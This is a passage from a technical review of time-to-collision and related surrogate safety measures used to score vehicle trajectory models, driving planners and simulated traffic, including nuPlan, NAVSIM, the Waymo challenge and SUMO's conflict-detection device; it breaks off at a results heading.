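The turning car's false TTC of 3.0 seconds could become the minimum for its encounter. *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis* recommends using the 15th percentile of an encounter's TTC values instead. A brief false value affects this percentile less than it affects the minimum. The paper also stresses that whether it is suitable to assume constant velocity depends on the context.

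Another option is to forecast a curve. Westhofen and colleagues describe motion models in which a vehicle keeps its speed and rate of turn, and so moves along a circle. This would remove the false collision with the waiting car, but the model would also forecast that a car near the end of its turn keeps circling when it is about to straighten out. If the analyst knows a vehicle's route, as in a simulator, the forecast can follow the lane instead. "Same path" in the definition of TTC can mean either a straight line or the lane ahead, and the two can give very different values in a turn.

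### Vehicles that narrowly miss a collision course

Even a perfect forecast gives an infinite TTC for vehicles that narrowly miss each other. This happens with the two cars at the right-angle crossing when both drive at 10 m/s and car A starts 30 m from the crossing and car B starts 40 m from it.

Post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrow the miss was. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the next one entering it:

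PET = (time the second enters) − (time the first leaves)

If both cars are 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, A's rear bumper leaves the shared area after 3.32 seconds and B's front bumper enters it after 3.69 seconds, so the PET is 0.37 seconds. Most people would call that a near miss, but no TTC threshold would include it.

PET needs no forecast because it uses only the times at which the vehicles actually passed, but it gives only one value per encounter, after the danger is over. It can also be long for a dangerous encounter, for example if B's driver brakes hard at the last moment and then waits several seconds before crossing. PET suits crossing paths better than car-following, where the two vehicles share the whole lane.

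The T2 indicator can be calculated during the approach. Borsos, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Are collision and crossing course surrogate safety indicators transferable?*, describe it as the expected time for the second road user to arrive at the conflict point. The two road users do not have to be on a collision course. In the example, B starts 3.7 seconds from the shared area, so T2 starts at 3.7 seconds. By the time A leaves the area, T2 has fallen to 0.37 seconds, the same as the PET.

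Borsos and colleagues argue that such cases matter because road users who are just off a collision course may brake or swerve as if they were on one. A driver can't tell from a distance that the other car will clear their path a third of a second before they get there. Using data on left-turning and oncoming vehicles at a signalised intersection, Borsos and colleagues found that T2 could replace TTC, but only with stricter thresholds. A four-second limit for TTC therefore can't be applied unchanged to T2. T2 still depends on a forecast of when the second vehicle will arrive.

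### Several possible paths

A driver approaching an intersection may go straight, turn or stop, and a single forecast covers only one of these. A probabilistic method gives each possible path a probability and calculates a TTC for every combination. If the first vehicle takes path i with probability pᵢ and the second takes path j with probability qⱼ, then

P(contact within τ seconds) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ · qⱼ · [TTCᵢⱼ ≤ τ]

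where the square bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. For the follower and leader with a 20 m gap, suppose there is a 70% chance that the leader keeps its speed, a 20% chance that it brakes at 3 m/s² and a 10% chance that it turns off the road. If the follower keeps its speed, the probability of contact within three seconds is 0.2, and within four seconds it is 0.9. The analyst now needs two thresholds, one for time and one for probability.

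Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the drivers choose independently. This is often wrong where paths cross, because one driver usually goes when the other gives way.

The possible paths usually come from recorded traffic. *Trajectory Prediction for Vehicle Conflict Identification at Intersections* reviews two ways of finding them. One matches each vehicle with the most similar typical path at that site. The other divides the road into small squares and counts where vehicles with a given position and speed ended up. Both favour normal driving, so their forecasts may be least reliable in dangerous encounters, where vehicles are often doing something unusual.

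Wang, Alonso-Mora and Wang (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Metric for Highway Driving Leveraging Multi-Modal Trajectory Predictions*, extended the idea with a neural network. For each vehicle near the one under study, the network estimates the probabilities of staying in lane, moving left and moving right, and predicts a spread of positions for each. At every future moment, the method multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre by the probability of a collision and by the expected severity, then adds up the results. The risk is the highest total over the forecast period. Unlike TTC, this measure accounts for how bad a crash would be, but it does not give a time. It also assumes only three manoeuvres, which works on a motorway but not at an intersection.

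### Learned forecasts

The Orlando study used a neural network to predict a single path for each vehicle. The network received five seconds of a vehicle's positions, speeds and headings, and predicted its position and heading for the next three seconds in half-second steps. The researchers drew a bounding box around each predicted position and took the time of the first step at which two vehicles' boxes overlapped as the TTC.

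They compared the network with constant velocity and with the method that divides the road into squares:

| Forecast | Average displacement error | Position error after 3 s | Heading error after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.43 m | 3.2 m | 11.0° |
| Probabilities from a grid | 0.83 m | 1.5 m | 2.2° |
| Neural network | 0.38 m | 0.7 m | 1.4° |

Using the network's forecasts and treating vehicles as boxes, the researchers found 240 pairs of vehicles with a minimum TTC of three seconds or less during the hour. When they used centre points instead, they found 102. At two seconds or less, they found 126 pairs with boxes and 11 with centre points. The method could not have counted pairs at a four-second threshold because the forecast stopped at three seconds.

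The errors in the table show that the network predicted ordinary movements much better than constant velocity did. This doesn't establish that it was better at finding dangerous encounters, because the study did not use the other two forecasts to count conflicts and did not compare any of the counts with crashes.

TTC is supposed to show what would happen if nobody took evasive action, but a network trained on real traffic learns from drivers who do. If it correctly predicts that a driver will brake in time, the predicted vehicle boxes never overlap and the encounter is not counted. A perfect forecast would give a finite TTC only before actual crashes. Any other overlap is a prediction that did not come true, either because a driver did something unexpected or because the network made a mistake. A more accurate forecast is therefore useful for warning drivers, but it is not necessarily a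 better measure of near misses.

In 2026, Bang and colleagues used a newer network to calculate a predicted PET for crossing traffic. Their system calculates TTC only for vehicles following one another, and it uses their current speeds rather than the network's forecasts. In Chattanooga, the network's average error after 2.4 seconds was 0.9 m, compared with 3.6 m for constant velocity. Even so, the system flagged 783 pairs of vehicles as crossing conflicts in ten minutes, while tracking only 842 vehicles. The researchers think this is partly because the network tends to predict that slowing or turning vehicles will continue straight on, which is the same error that constant velocity makes.

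### Judging a model by its own forecast

A learned forecast also makes the test circular if it comes from the model under test, because the model then supplies both the behaviour and the standard for judging it. Suppose a trajectory model predicts that a driver turning left will give way to an oncoming car. The cars never meet in that prediction, so the TTC calculated from it is infinite. If the real driver would have pulled out, the prediction is wrong, but the same mistake removes the low TTC that could have revealed it. A model that always predicted that everyone would give way would get a perfect safety score.

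Researchers can avoid assuming that vehicles keep their speed and path by comparing a model's predictions with what the vehicles in a recording went on to do. The Orlando and Chattanooga studies both did this when they measured displacement error, but they did not check their conflict counts this way.

When a model generates new traffic, there is no recording of what should have happened, so the outcome has to come from a simulation. The model moves the vehicles, and a separate program calculates TTC from their positions and speeds, as SUMO did for Ranjan and colleagues. A model can then lower its count only by moving the vehicles differently, not by predicting more optimistically. The separate program still has to forecast the vehicles' movement, and it makes errors in turns and at crossings. These errors are the same for every model only if the models produce similar movements. Researchers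 can calculate PET from the simulated passages without a forecast, and they can count collisions in the simulation directly.

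## How trajectory models are scored, and where time-to-collision enters

In most tests of trajectory models, the researcher gives the model the first few seconds of a recording of real traffic and measures how far its predictions are from the positions the vehicles later reached. These tests involve no simulation and no TTC.

### Displacement errors and likelihood scores

Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over all predicted time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

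ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|

FDE = |p̂_T − p_T|

In these formulas, pₜ is the recorded position at step t, p̂ₜ is the predicted one, and T is the number of steps. If a prediction is off by 0.5 m after one second, 1.0 m after two and 1.5 m after three, its ADE is 1.0 m and its FDE is 1.5 m.

Many models predict several possible paths for each vehicle. The best-of-several metrics, minADE and minFDE, use only the prediction with the smallest error. A model that predicts six paths can therefore score well if one is accurate, even if the other five are absurd. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* cites this objection from a 2023 thesis by Dendorfer, who wanted researchers to judge the whole set of predictions.

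Likelihood scores use the whole set of predictions. The researcher draws many predicted positions from the model, smooths them into a probability density, and reads off the density p at the vehicle's recorded position. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, averaged over the time steps, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.5 per square metre at the recorded position gives a score of 0.7, while a density of 0.05 gives 3.0.

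These scores became standard because they are practical. Researchers need only a recording to compute them, and can reuse it for every new model. Displacement errors are in metres, so researchers can compare any models that predict the same number of seconds ahead. They can also train models directly on these scores, because a small change in the predicted position usually makes a small change in the score. Ranjan and colleagues, for example, trained their model to give the recorded positions a high likelihood.

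### Two predictions with the same error

Displacement error does not depend on where the other vehicles are. Suppose a recording shows a car driving straight at 10 m/s and an oncoming car in the next lane, also at 10 m/s. Their centres start 60 m apart along the road. The lane centres are 3 m apart and each car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, so the cars pass with a gap of 1.2 m between them.

One model predicts that the first car will drift to the right, onto an empty shoulder, by 0.5 m every second. Another predicts the same drift to the left. The errors after one, two and three seconds are 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m in both cases:

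| Prediction | ADE | FDE | TTC at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts right, onto the shoulder | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | infinite |
| Drifts left, towards the oncoming car | 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 2.8 s |

In the second prediction, the front corners of the cars collide after 2.8 seconds. A researcher who looked only at ADE and FDE would call the models equally good.

A model can also have a small average error but make a few large ones. Ranjan and colleagues found that their model had low displacement errors on recorded data, but the vehicles broke traffic rules once the model controlled them.

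### Planner benchmarks

Ranjan and colleagues write that TTC is well known in traffic safety but "rarely used in trajectory models". Their footnote cites the FHWA report by Gettman and Head, which supports the first claim but dates from 2003, so it cannot support the second. Whether TTC is rare depends on the use. Researchers can include it in a planner's score, look for low values in generated traffic, or compare a predicted time of collision with the recorded one.

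A planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's own path. Its output is a trajectory, so a learned planner is a trajectory model in a broad sense. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used test that draws on 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The open-loop part compares the planner's path with the human driver's and accepts average displacement errors of up to 8 m. The closed-loop part lets the planner move the car and includes TTC as one of the terms in its score.

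nuPlan calculates TTC in the usual way for objects ahead, crossing traffic, and objects alongside while the car is changing lanes or in an intersection. The result is a pass or a fail. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), a planner passes only if its TTC is above 0.95 seconds. The score for a scenario, between 0 and 1, is

score = gates × (5·TTC + 5·progress + 4·speed limit + 2·comfort) / 16

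The gates are conditions such as causing no collision and staying on the road. A serious violation of any one reduces the score to zero. A planner that does everything else perfectly but fails on time-to-collision scores 11/16, or 0.69.

nuPlan's open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested UrbanDriver, a learned planner, which scored 0.90 in the open-loop test but 0.68 in the closed-loop test, where the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. A simple rule-based planner scored 0.30 in the open-loop test and 0.73 in the closed-loop test. TTC is only one part of the closed-loop score, so TTC alone does not explain the reversal.

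In a public competition on nuPlan, four teams passed the TTC test in 88% to 93% of these closed-loop scenarios. Their average collision scores were higher, at 93% to 99%, so some scenarios had dangerous moments that failed the TTC test but did not end in an at-fault collision. When the other vehicles could react, the same teams passed the TTC test in 91% to 95% of scenarios, so some of the earlier failures apparently came from recorded vehicles that could not brake for the planner's car.

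Recent papers still use the TTC term. *nuPlan-R* (2025) makes the surrounding traffic more reactive and adds two measures, but keeps the original score. *ASSCG* (2026) describes the same TTC test among its metrics.

The newer benchmark NAVSIM gives TTC even more weight. As *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, a simulated controller follows the planner's path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. At every step, the benchmark calculates the TTC of the planner's car. If it falls below a fixed threshold even once, the TTC term drops from 1 to 0. The scoring function comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner built for nuPlan, so the threshold is probably also close to one second. The score is

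score = no collision × on the road × (5·TTC + 5·progress + 2·comfort) / 12

A planner with a progress score of 0.9 and full marks on every other measure scores 0.96 overall. If its TTC falls below the threshold for a tenth of a second, its overall score drops to 0.54. *ReactDrive* (November 2026) still uses these weights.

The second version of NAVSIM adds terms for lane keeping and comfort, which reduces the TTC share from 5/12 to 5/16, according to the weights in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). It also automatically gives the planner a 1 on any term where the human driver's recorded path scores 0, according to *PlanWAM* (2026).

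This rule would rarely matter for TTC on the original test scenes. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports TTC scores of 100% for human drivers and 89.9% for PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed scored lower even though it simulates several candidate paths and selects one using a score much like nuPlan's (*CaRL*, 2025). It has to forecast what other vehicles will do, and presumably sometimes gets this wrong.

Individual studies use TTC in planner tests too, often with higher cut-offs. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, tested a planner that slows down where hidden vehicles might appear. They used 100 recorded scenes, each eight seconds long, in which something blocked the car's view of other road users. The planner controlled only the car's speed along its recorded path. They counted the frames in which the car was less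 than three seconds from a collision:

| Planner | Frames under 3 s | Mean minimum TTC | Average TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden vehicles | 16.29 | 3.59 s | 7.59 s |
| Predicts paths for hidden vehicles | 14.35 | 4.32 s | 13.16 s |
| Uses the new risk map | 5.41 | 7.72 s | 35.14 s |

At ten frames a second, the planner that predicts paths spent 1.4 seconds per scene with a TTC under three seconds, while the new planner spent about 0.5 seconds. The comparison includes no measure of progress, so the new planner may have chosen better moments to slow down, or it may simply have driven more slowly, which would also tend to raise TTC.

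It is therefore wrong to say that planners are rarely scored on time-to-collision (TTC). Researchers can also test a prediction model on TTC indirectly by putting it inside a planner and scoring the resulting driving, as *Closing the Loop* (2025) did with nuPlan's score. Tests of prediction models on their own still usually measure displacement and likelihood.

### Generated traffic

Ranjan and colleagues were interested in generated traffic, where a model moves all the vehicles. The best-known benchmark for this is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, run by the self-driving company Waymo. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It does this 32 times per scene so the benchmark can compare the recording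 with a range of possible outcomes.

The benchmark calculates TTC only when one road user is following another. It leaves out crossing traffic, so a car about to hit another from the side doesn't affect this measure. The benchmark sorts the TTC values from the 32 simulated versions into a histogram and checks how likely the recorded values are under it, without setting a cut-off between safe and dangerous values. If a quarter of a vehicle's simulated values fall into the same bin as its recorded value, the likelihood at that moment is about 0.25.

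TTC is one of nine measures. Collisions and departures from the road count double, so TTC has a weight of about 1/11. In practice it matters even less, because it hardly separates good models from bad ones. The following likelihoods come from the 2023 results, with scores recalculated after a correction to the benchmark that December:

| Model | TTC | Collisions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
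| Random positions | 0.734 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| Constant velocity | 0.737 | 0.345 | 0.287 |
| Best entry | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

The random model put every road user within a few tens of centimetres of the same spot, yet its TTC score was 0.734, not far below the 0.881 of a perfect copy. This is probably because most road users, at most moments, are not closing in on anyone ahead, so a model that generates no finite TTC values is right most of the time. TTC has a weight of 1/11 in the overall score, so the gap in TTC scores accounts for only about 2% of the overall difference between the random model and the copy.

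The same results show that ADE is poorly suited to generated traffic. The top-ranked entry had an ADE of 3.86 m, while a lower-ranked one had 2.13 m. Montali and colleagues point out that a driver usually has several realistic options, so a generated vehicle can behave sensibly and still end up far from the recording. Their overall score agreed better with minADE than with ADE.

Before the Waymo challenge, researchers mostly used measures other than TTC. Montali and colleagues compared 13 earlier ways of evaluating simulated traffic. Ten included a collision rate and nine a displacement error, but the comparison has no separate category for TTC. The Waymo challenge brought TTC into wider use, and *UniMM* (2025) still lists it among the challenge's measures. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) instead counts how many simulated road users reach their goals, collide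 or leave the road.

Papers on traffic-generation models entered in the Waymo challenge routinely report a TTC likelihood, but it covers only car-following and has little influence on the result. Few papers still seem to count the low-TTC encounters that a model produces, including those between crossing vehicles.

The main features of the benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | What it tests | TTC result | Weight of TTC |
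|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | One car's planner | Pass above 0.95 s | 5/16 |
| NAVSIM, first version | One car's path over 4 s | Pass if always above a fixed threshold | 5/12 |
| NAVSIM, second version | One car's path over 4 s | Same, with shared human failures forgiven | 5/16 |
| Waymo Open Sim Agents (2023) | All road users over 8 s | Likelihood of the recorded values | about 1/11 |

For nuPlan and NAVSIM, the weight applies after the gates.

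### Errors in the predicted time of collision

A researcher can also test how well a model predicts danger by checking whether it predicts the collisions in the recording and gets their timing right. The predicted time until a collision is similar to TTC but not identical, because the predicted vehicles may brake or turn before they touch.

Recordings of crashes are hard to find, so Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios*, made their own in a driving simulator. Volunteers drove through virtual traffic in which other cars suddenly cut in, merged or braked. This produced 1,879 usable events, 38% of which ended in a collision. The researchers then trained several prediction models on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

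For events with a collision, a prediction counted as a miss if its time of impact was wrong by more than 0.25 seconds. The researchers also counted how often a model failed to predict any collision in its six attempts. Their own model mistimed about 15% of the collisions, compared with 44% for constant velocity, and failed to predict 8% to 9% at all, depending on the version.

Of two existing models, MTR and HPNet, MTR had the lower displacement error on most of the collision data. In events where the crash came between two and five seconds after the start, its minADE was 1.94 m, against 2.49 m for HPNet. But HPNet predicted the timing of crashes better, mistiming 16.5% of collisions against 19.1% for MTR. Someone who used ADE to choose a model for collision warnings could therefore pick the wrong one. The differences are modest, and the crashes come from a small group of drivers in a simulator,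 so the ranking might change on real data.

This use of collision times seems to be rare, and Ranjan and colleagues' claim fits it best. Ordinary recordings contain hardly any crashes, so most have no collision time to compare with the predicted one. A researcher could instead compare constant-velocity TTC in the prediction and the recording, but both values would often be infinite.

### Training with time-to-collision

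TTC can be an input to a model without being part of its score. The 2026 pedestrian study uses TTC as an input to its prediction model but scores the predictions by displacement error. The data are drone recordings of one intersection without signals in Aachen, Germany. The model predicts 2.4 seconds of a pedestrian's movement from the preceding 1.6 seconds. Its inputs are the pedestrian's positions, the TTC to each of up to nine vehicles, and whether the pedestrian is in one of four crossing areas.

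On 59,095 test samples, the extra information reduced ADE by about 3%, from 0.190 m to 0.184 m. The number of samples with an ADE above 1 m fell by about a third, from 161 to 107. Many of these samples overlap in time, so the number of separate mistakes is smaller. The study added TTC and the crossing areas at the same time, so we can't tell how much TTC contributed.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers supplied the extra information. In an earlier experiment, they appended the values directly to the positions, and ADE rose from 0.210 m to 1.562 m. The model that worked began by compressing the TTC values and crossing areas separately. The coding of missing values may have contributed to the earlier model's error. The researchers entered a large number for vehicles not on a collision course and zero for empty places in the list of nine, although a TTC of zero would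 normally mean contact.

An earlier pedestrian study, *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux, 2023), used TTC both to compare models and to train one. It compared neural networks with rule-based models on data ranging from quiet outdoor scenes to crowded laboratory corridors. The neural networks had lower displacement errors at every density, but their predicted pedestrians collided more often.

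To compare near misses, the researchers took each pedestrian's lowest TTC to any neighbour at each moment, capped it at 12 seconds, averaged the capped values, and inverted the average. They call the 12-second cap arbitrary, but it affects the result. If half the values are 2 seconds and the other half are infinite, a 12-second cap gives an average of 7 seconds and an inverse of 0.14 per second, while a 6-second cap gives 4 seconds and 0.25 per second.

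Korbmacher and colleagues then added a penalty for low TTC to the training of one network:

penalty = 1 / (1 + exp(s·(TTC − δ)))

The penalty is 0.5 when TTC equals δ, approaches 1 well below δ if s is large enough, and is 0 when TTC is infinite, so TTC needs no upper limit. In the quiet scenes, the penalty halved the proportion of predictions with collisions without raising ADE. In the crowded scenes, it reduced this proportion by 20%, and ADE also fell.

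### Reasons for avoiding time-to-collision

One obstacle to using TTC is that it must be calculated for pairs of road users, whereas ADE can be calculated for one vehicle at a time. A scene with 128 road users contains 8,128 pairs. If a model gives six possible paths for each road user, every pair has 36 combinations, many of which make no sense together. Karnchanachari and colleagues tried generating traffic with a prediction model, but it predicted each vehicle independently and produced paths that collided. This is a good reason to leave TTC out of tests that treat vehicles separately. It does not apply to generated traffic, where a simulation gives every vehicle one position at each moment, or to planners, where only the pairs that include the planner's car matter.

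Most pairs also have an infinite TTC, which is a problem for averages and for models that take TTC as an input. Jia and colleagues report an average TTC of 35 seconds over all pairs, but their definition does not specify a value for pairs that would never collide, so nobody can reproduce the figure from it. Counting only encounters below a threshold avoids the problem, since an infinite TTC is above any threshold. The pass-or-fail tests in nuPlan and NAVSIM avoid it in the same way.

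A count or a pass mark needs a cut-off, and the TTC cut-offs in use differ widely. A car with a minimum TTC of two seconds passes in nuPlan, but Jia and colleagues and Ranjan and colleagues would both count it as a concern. Researchers who prefer displacement errors also choose cut-offs. In nuPlan, a path is a miss if it strays more than 6 m from the human's within three seconds, and the 2026 pedestrian study set its limit for large errors at 1 m without claiming that this separates safe from unsafe predictions. Needing a cut-off is therefore not a weakness specific to TTC, although the choice must be justified.

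The most serious objection is that a model can get good TTC values by driving too timidly. A car that stays far behind everyone else rarely has a low TTC, and if all the cars stand still, TTC is always infinite. Montali and colleagues make the same point about collision rates, which a model can reduce to zero by not moving. The benchmarks include a progress term to discourage this, but it is too weak to remove the incentive. In nuPlan, suppose one planner covers the full distance but fails on TTC, while another covers half the distance and passes. If both are otherwise perfect, the first scores 11/16, or 0.69, and the second scores 13.5/16, or 0.84. A planner needs only 20% of the human driver's progress to avoid a score of zero.

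nuPlan also ignores some of the danger that timid driving causes. If the planner brakes for no reason, the car behind may come dangerously close, but the benchmark does not calculate TTC for vehicles behind the planner's car. It also doesn't blame the planner if that car runs into it. Karnchanachari and colleagues admit that their metrics "reward conservative driving" and that such planners may score better than those that try to drive like people. A count that covers every pair of vehicles would include the car behind, but it would still favour traffic in which everyone keeps far apart.

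### Matching human traffic

Montali and colleagues avoid rewarding timid driving by scoring generated traffic on realism. In their view, traffic is realistic if it has the same distribution of behaviour as human traffic, including its close calls. Suppose human drivers spend 10% of their time behind another car with a TTC below four seconds. A model that produces 2% would score better than one that produces 10% if a higher TTC were always better. Judged on realism, its drivers are too cautious, and those of a model that produces 30% are too aggressive.

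They want this because developers use generated traffic to test whether a self-driving car can cope with other road users. If the simulated drivers always keep a safe distance and give way, a bad planner may get through the test without a collision. Several entrants in the Waymo challenge removed predicted collisions from their traffic. Montali and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the rare dangerous events that a test should include, and even hide collisions that the self-driving car caused.

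Whether a higher or lower TTC is better thus depends on the purpose, even within one study. Jia and colleagues wanted high values from their planner but low ones from the program that generated dangerous scenes for its training. Those scenes had an average TTC of 24.5 seconds, compared with 70.4 seconds in the original recordings, which the researchers counted as a success. Matching human traffic would have been the wrong aim for either the planner or the program. A planner's designer may reasonably want it to have fewer close calls than human drivers do.

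A weakness of matching is that the rarest events are the hardest to match. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's recordings contain few examples of very dangerous driving. A model that reproduces the common TTC values well could still be badly wrong about the lowest ones, with little effect on its score. The small gap between the random model and the copied recording suggests that the Waymo measure is not sensitive enough to detect such errors. Directly comparing how often TTC falls below several low values would be more informative but would need many more hours of traffic.

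Matching is the better aim for a traffic authority that wants to know how an intersection will work, because the generated drivers should behave like the real ones. This requires TTC values from real traffic at the same place. Traffic from SUMO, which Ranjan and colleagues used to train their models, is only a partial substitute, because SUMO's rule-based drivers may behave differently from people near a collision.

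## Counting encounters under four seconds at a simulated intersection

To summarize an intersection's TTC values in one number, a researcher has to decide which vehicles to pair, when an encounter begins and ends, and how low its TTC must fall for it to count. Ranjan and colleagues took their four-second threshold from an earlier paper and used a module that comes with SUMO for the rest.

### How SUMO pairs vehicles

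The module is a virtual device that the user attaches to individual vehicles. Its documentation, SUMO's *SSM Device*, explains how to equip one vehicle or many. In the output, the "ego" is the vehicle that carries the device and the "foe" is the other vehicle in the pair, according to a reply in the sumo-user mailing list's *SSM devise* (2021). A vehicle without a device can still be a foe, but it produces no records of its own.

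At every time step, the device searches for other vehicles within 50 m along the road. It searches ahead and behind, and at each junction ahead it also searches back along the other approaches, so it finds cars coming from a side street. It then classifies each pair by the lanes that the two vehicles are due to use:

| Type | Lanes | TTC is finite if | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | The same throughout | The follower is faster | Gap / closing speed |
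| Merging | Different, then shared | The later vehicle reaches the shared lane before the earlier one has fully entered it | Later vehicle's distance to the shared lane / its speed |
| Crossing | Different before and after | The later vehicle reaches the shared area before the earlier one has left it | Later vehicle's distance to the shared area / its speed |

If two merging vehicles would not touch at the start of the shared lane, SUMO's published source code also checks whether the later one would catch up with the other afterwards.

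When one vehicle follows another, the gap runs from bumper to bumper, and when their paths cross, the distance runs from the front bumper to the edge of the other vehicle's path. In the right-angle crossing where car B starts 34 m away, B's front bumper reaches A's path after 3.1 seconds, before A's rear bumper leaves B's path at 3.3 seconds, so the device records a TTC of 3.1 seconds. The calculation with rectangles gives the same result. These rules avoid the errors in the formula that Ranjan and colleagues printed.

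Because the device measures distances along the lanes, it does not falsely predict a collision when a turning car briefly points at another car. However, it ignores sideways conflicts with traffic in neighbouring or opposite lanes and treats every crossing as a right angle, both of which its documentation lists as known deficiencies. SUMO's own drivers normally keep to their lanes, so the missing sideways conflicts matter little for them. A trajectory model produces coordinates that are not tied to lanes, so its vehicles may drift, and a car that drifts towards an oncoming car in the next lane may add nothing to the count.

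The device also pairs vehicles that could not collide directly. A 2019 version of its code, *MSDevice_SSM.cpp* (Krajzewicz, Behrisch and colleagues, 2013), pairs a car with every vehicle ahead of it in its lane and within range, not only the nearest. A car approaching a queue therefore gets a separate TTC for each car in the queue, as if the nearer ones were not there. The current documentation mentions no rule against this. A comment at the top of the code still reads: "Preliminary implementation. Use with care."

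### When an encounter counts

The device opens a record when another vehicle first comes within range, before there is any danger, and updates the minimum TTC at every step. If the other vehicle goes out of range, the device waits five seconds in case it returns, then closes the record. If either vehicle leaves the simulation, the device closes the record at once. It compares the minimum TTC with the threshold (3.0 seconds by default) only after closing the record, then either saves or deletes the record.

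If a car creeps forward behind the same leader and its time-to-collision falls below the threshold five times, this counts as one encounter. The same two vehicles can produce a new encounter if they separate for more than five seconds and meet again. In the current code, they can also produce one if both leave one crossing area and another conflict lies ahead.

By default, the device calculates several measures, including TTC, and saves a record if any one of them passes its limit. The others include post-encroachment time, with a limit of two seconds, and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), with a limit of 3 m/s². DRAC is the constant braking a following vehicle needs to match the leader's speed before contact. A researcher who wants only low-TTC encounters has to switch off the other measures or filter the records by minimum TTC. Ranjan and colleagues mention only the TTC threshold,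 so a reader can't tell which of these they did, if either.

If both vehicles in an encounter carry a device, the log contains the encounter twice. On the mailing list hosted by Eclipse (2019), a user posted 18 records that formed nine pairs, and the two records in each pair had the same vehicles and the same minimum TTC. The reply confirmed that every device records conflicts independently and that each pair of records was a single conflict.

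The documentation now describes an option that excludes records by type, such as all those in which the ego was in front. It drops a record if the pair had the excluded type at even one time step, so it can remove more than the duplicates. Two of the nine conflicts in the user's sample began as merging and turned into following, and the ego's role changed during the encounter. The option would delete both records of each of these conflicts, which were also the most severe, as the only two with a minimum TTC of zero. Matching the records by vehicle names and times is a safer way to remove the duplicates.

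Ranjan and colleagues do not report how many vehicles carried a device or whether they removed duplicates. They note that different encounters may involve the same vehicles at different points in their trajectories. Both totals are odd, so the encounters cannot all have been recorded twice, but many could have been.

Such details can change a count considerably. In the sumo-user mailing list's *Questions about SSM device* (2021), a user reported that FHWA's conflict software counted 600 conflicts and SUMO's device counted 800 in the same simulation, with the same TTC and PET limits. Someone replied that small differences in calculation can have a large effect when the result depends on thresholds. Nobody in the exchange examined the individual conflicts to find the cause.

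### Time exposed and time integrated TTC

A count gives the same weight to an encounter that stays below the threshold for a tenth of a second and one that stays there for ten seconds. Two related measures account for this duration. Westhofen (2026), in *Criticality Metrics*, traces both to Minderhoud and Bovy (2001).

Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time that a pair spends at or below a threshold τ:

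TET = ∫ [TTC(t) ≤ τ] dt

As before, the square bracket is either 1 or 0. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also includes how far below the threshold the value lies:

TIT = ∫ [TTC(t) ≤ τ] · (τ − TTC(t)) dt

When data are recorded at discrete time steps, the integrals become sums over the steps, multiplied by the step length. TET is in seconds and TIT is in seconds squared.

Suppose one car follows another with a TTC of 3.5 seconds for six seconds, and a second pair has a TTC of 1.0 seconds for one second. With a threshold of four seconds, each pair adds one to the count:

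| Encounter | Minimum TTC | TET | TIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s for six seconds | 3.5 s | 6 s | 3 s² |
| 1.0 s for one second | 1.0 s | 1 s | 3 s² |

The mild encounter scores worse on TET, but the two encounters score equally on TIT. Westhofen considers TIT more accurate because TET records only whether TTC is below the threshold at each moment. Brief fluctuations affect both measures less than they affect a single TTC value, since one bad measurement adds only one time step to the total. Westhofen found no established limits for either measure, so an analyst can use them to compare two designs or models but has no standard for calling a single result dangerous.

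SUMO's device does not calculate TET or TIT. By default it saves only the extreme TTC values for each encounter, but it can save the whole series, from which a researcher could calculate both.

### The experiment by Ranjan and colleagues

The simulated intersection is a copy of a real one beside a university campus. Vehicles arrive from the south, west and east, and the northern arm is one-way outbound. The three approaches have eight lanes in total, and the signals run on a 90-second cycle with phases that respond to traffic. The researchers matched the simulated flows and speeds to the real site, then used SUMO's own driver models to generate 36 hours of training data at 900 to 1,100 vehicles an hour.

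The researchers trained two versions of a model built on Trajectron++, an existing network. Both receive the state of the traffic signal, but only the improved version also receives the vehicle's place in the intersection. The researchers divided every path into an approach, a middle part and an exit, and this version receives which part the vehicle is in and how far it is from the end of that part.

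The test was closed-loop and worked as follows:

1. **Start.** A vehicle enters the simulation, and the model receives the first two seconds of its true motion, as driven by SUMO.
2. **Predict.** The model produces a probability distribution over the vehicle's next positions.
3. **Move.** SUMO moves the vehicle to the most likely position, which becomes part of the input for the next prediction.
4. **Repeat.** The model drives the vehicle in this way until it leaves the simulation, at the same time as all the others.

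The test covered 4,000 seconds of traffic not used to train the models, with 1,026 vehicles. Besides encounters under four seconds, the researchers counted three kinds of faulty driving. Red-light violations include right turns on red, which the study did not allow. A mid-intersection stop occurs when a vehicle moves at 8 km/h or less for at least two seconds between the crosswalks. A pre-stopbar stop occurs when a vehicle with a green light stays still or moves off at less than 0.5 m/s.

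### Results in total and by approach

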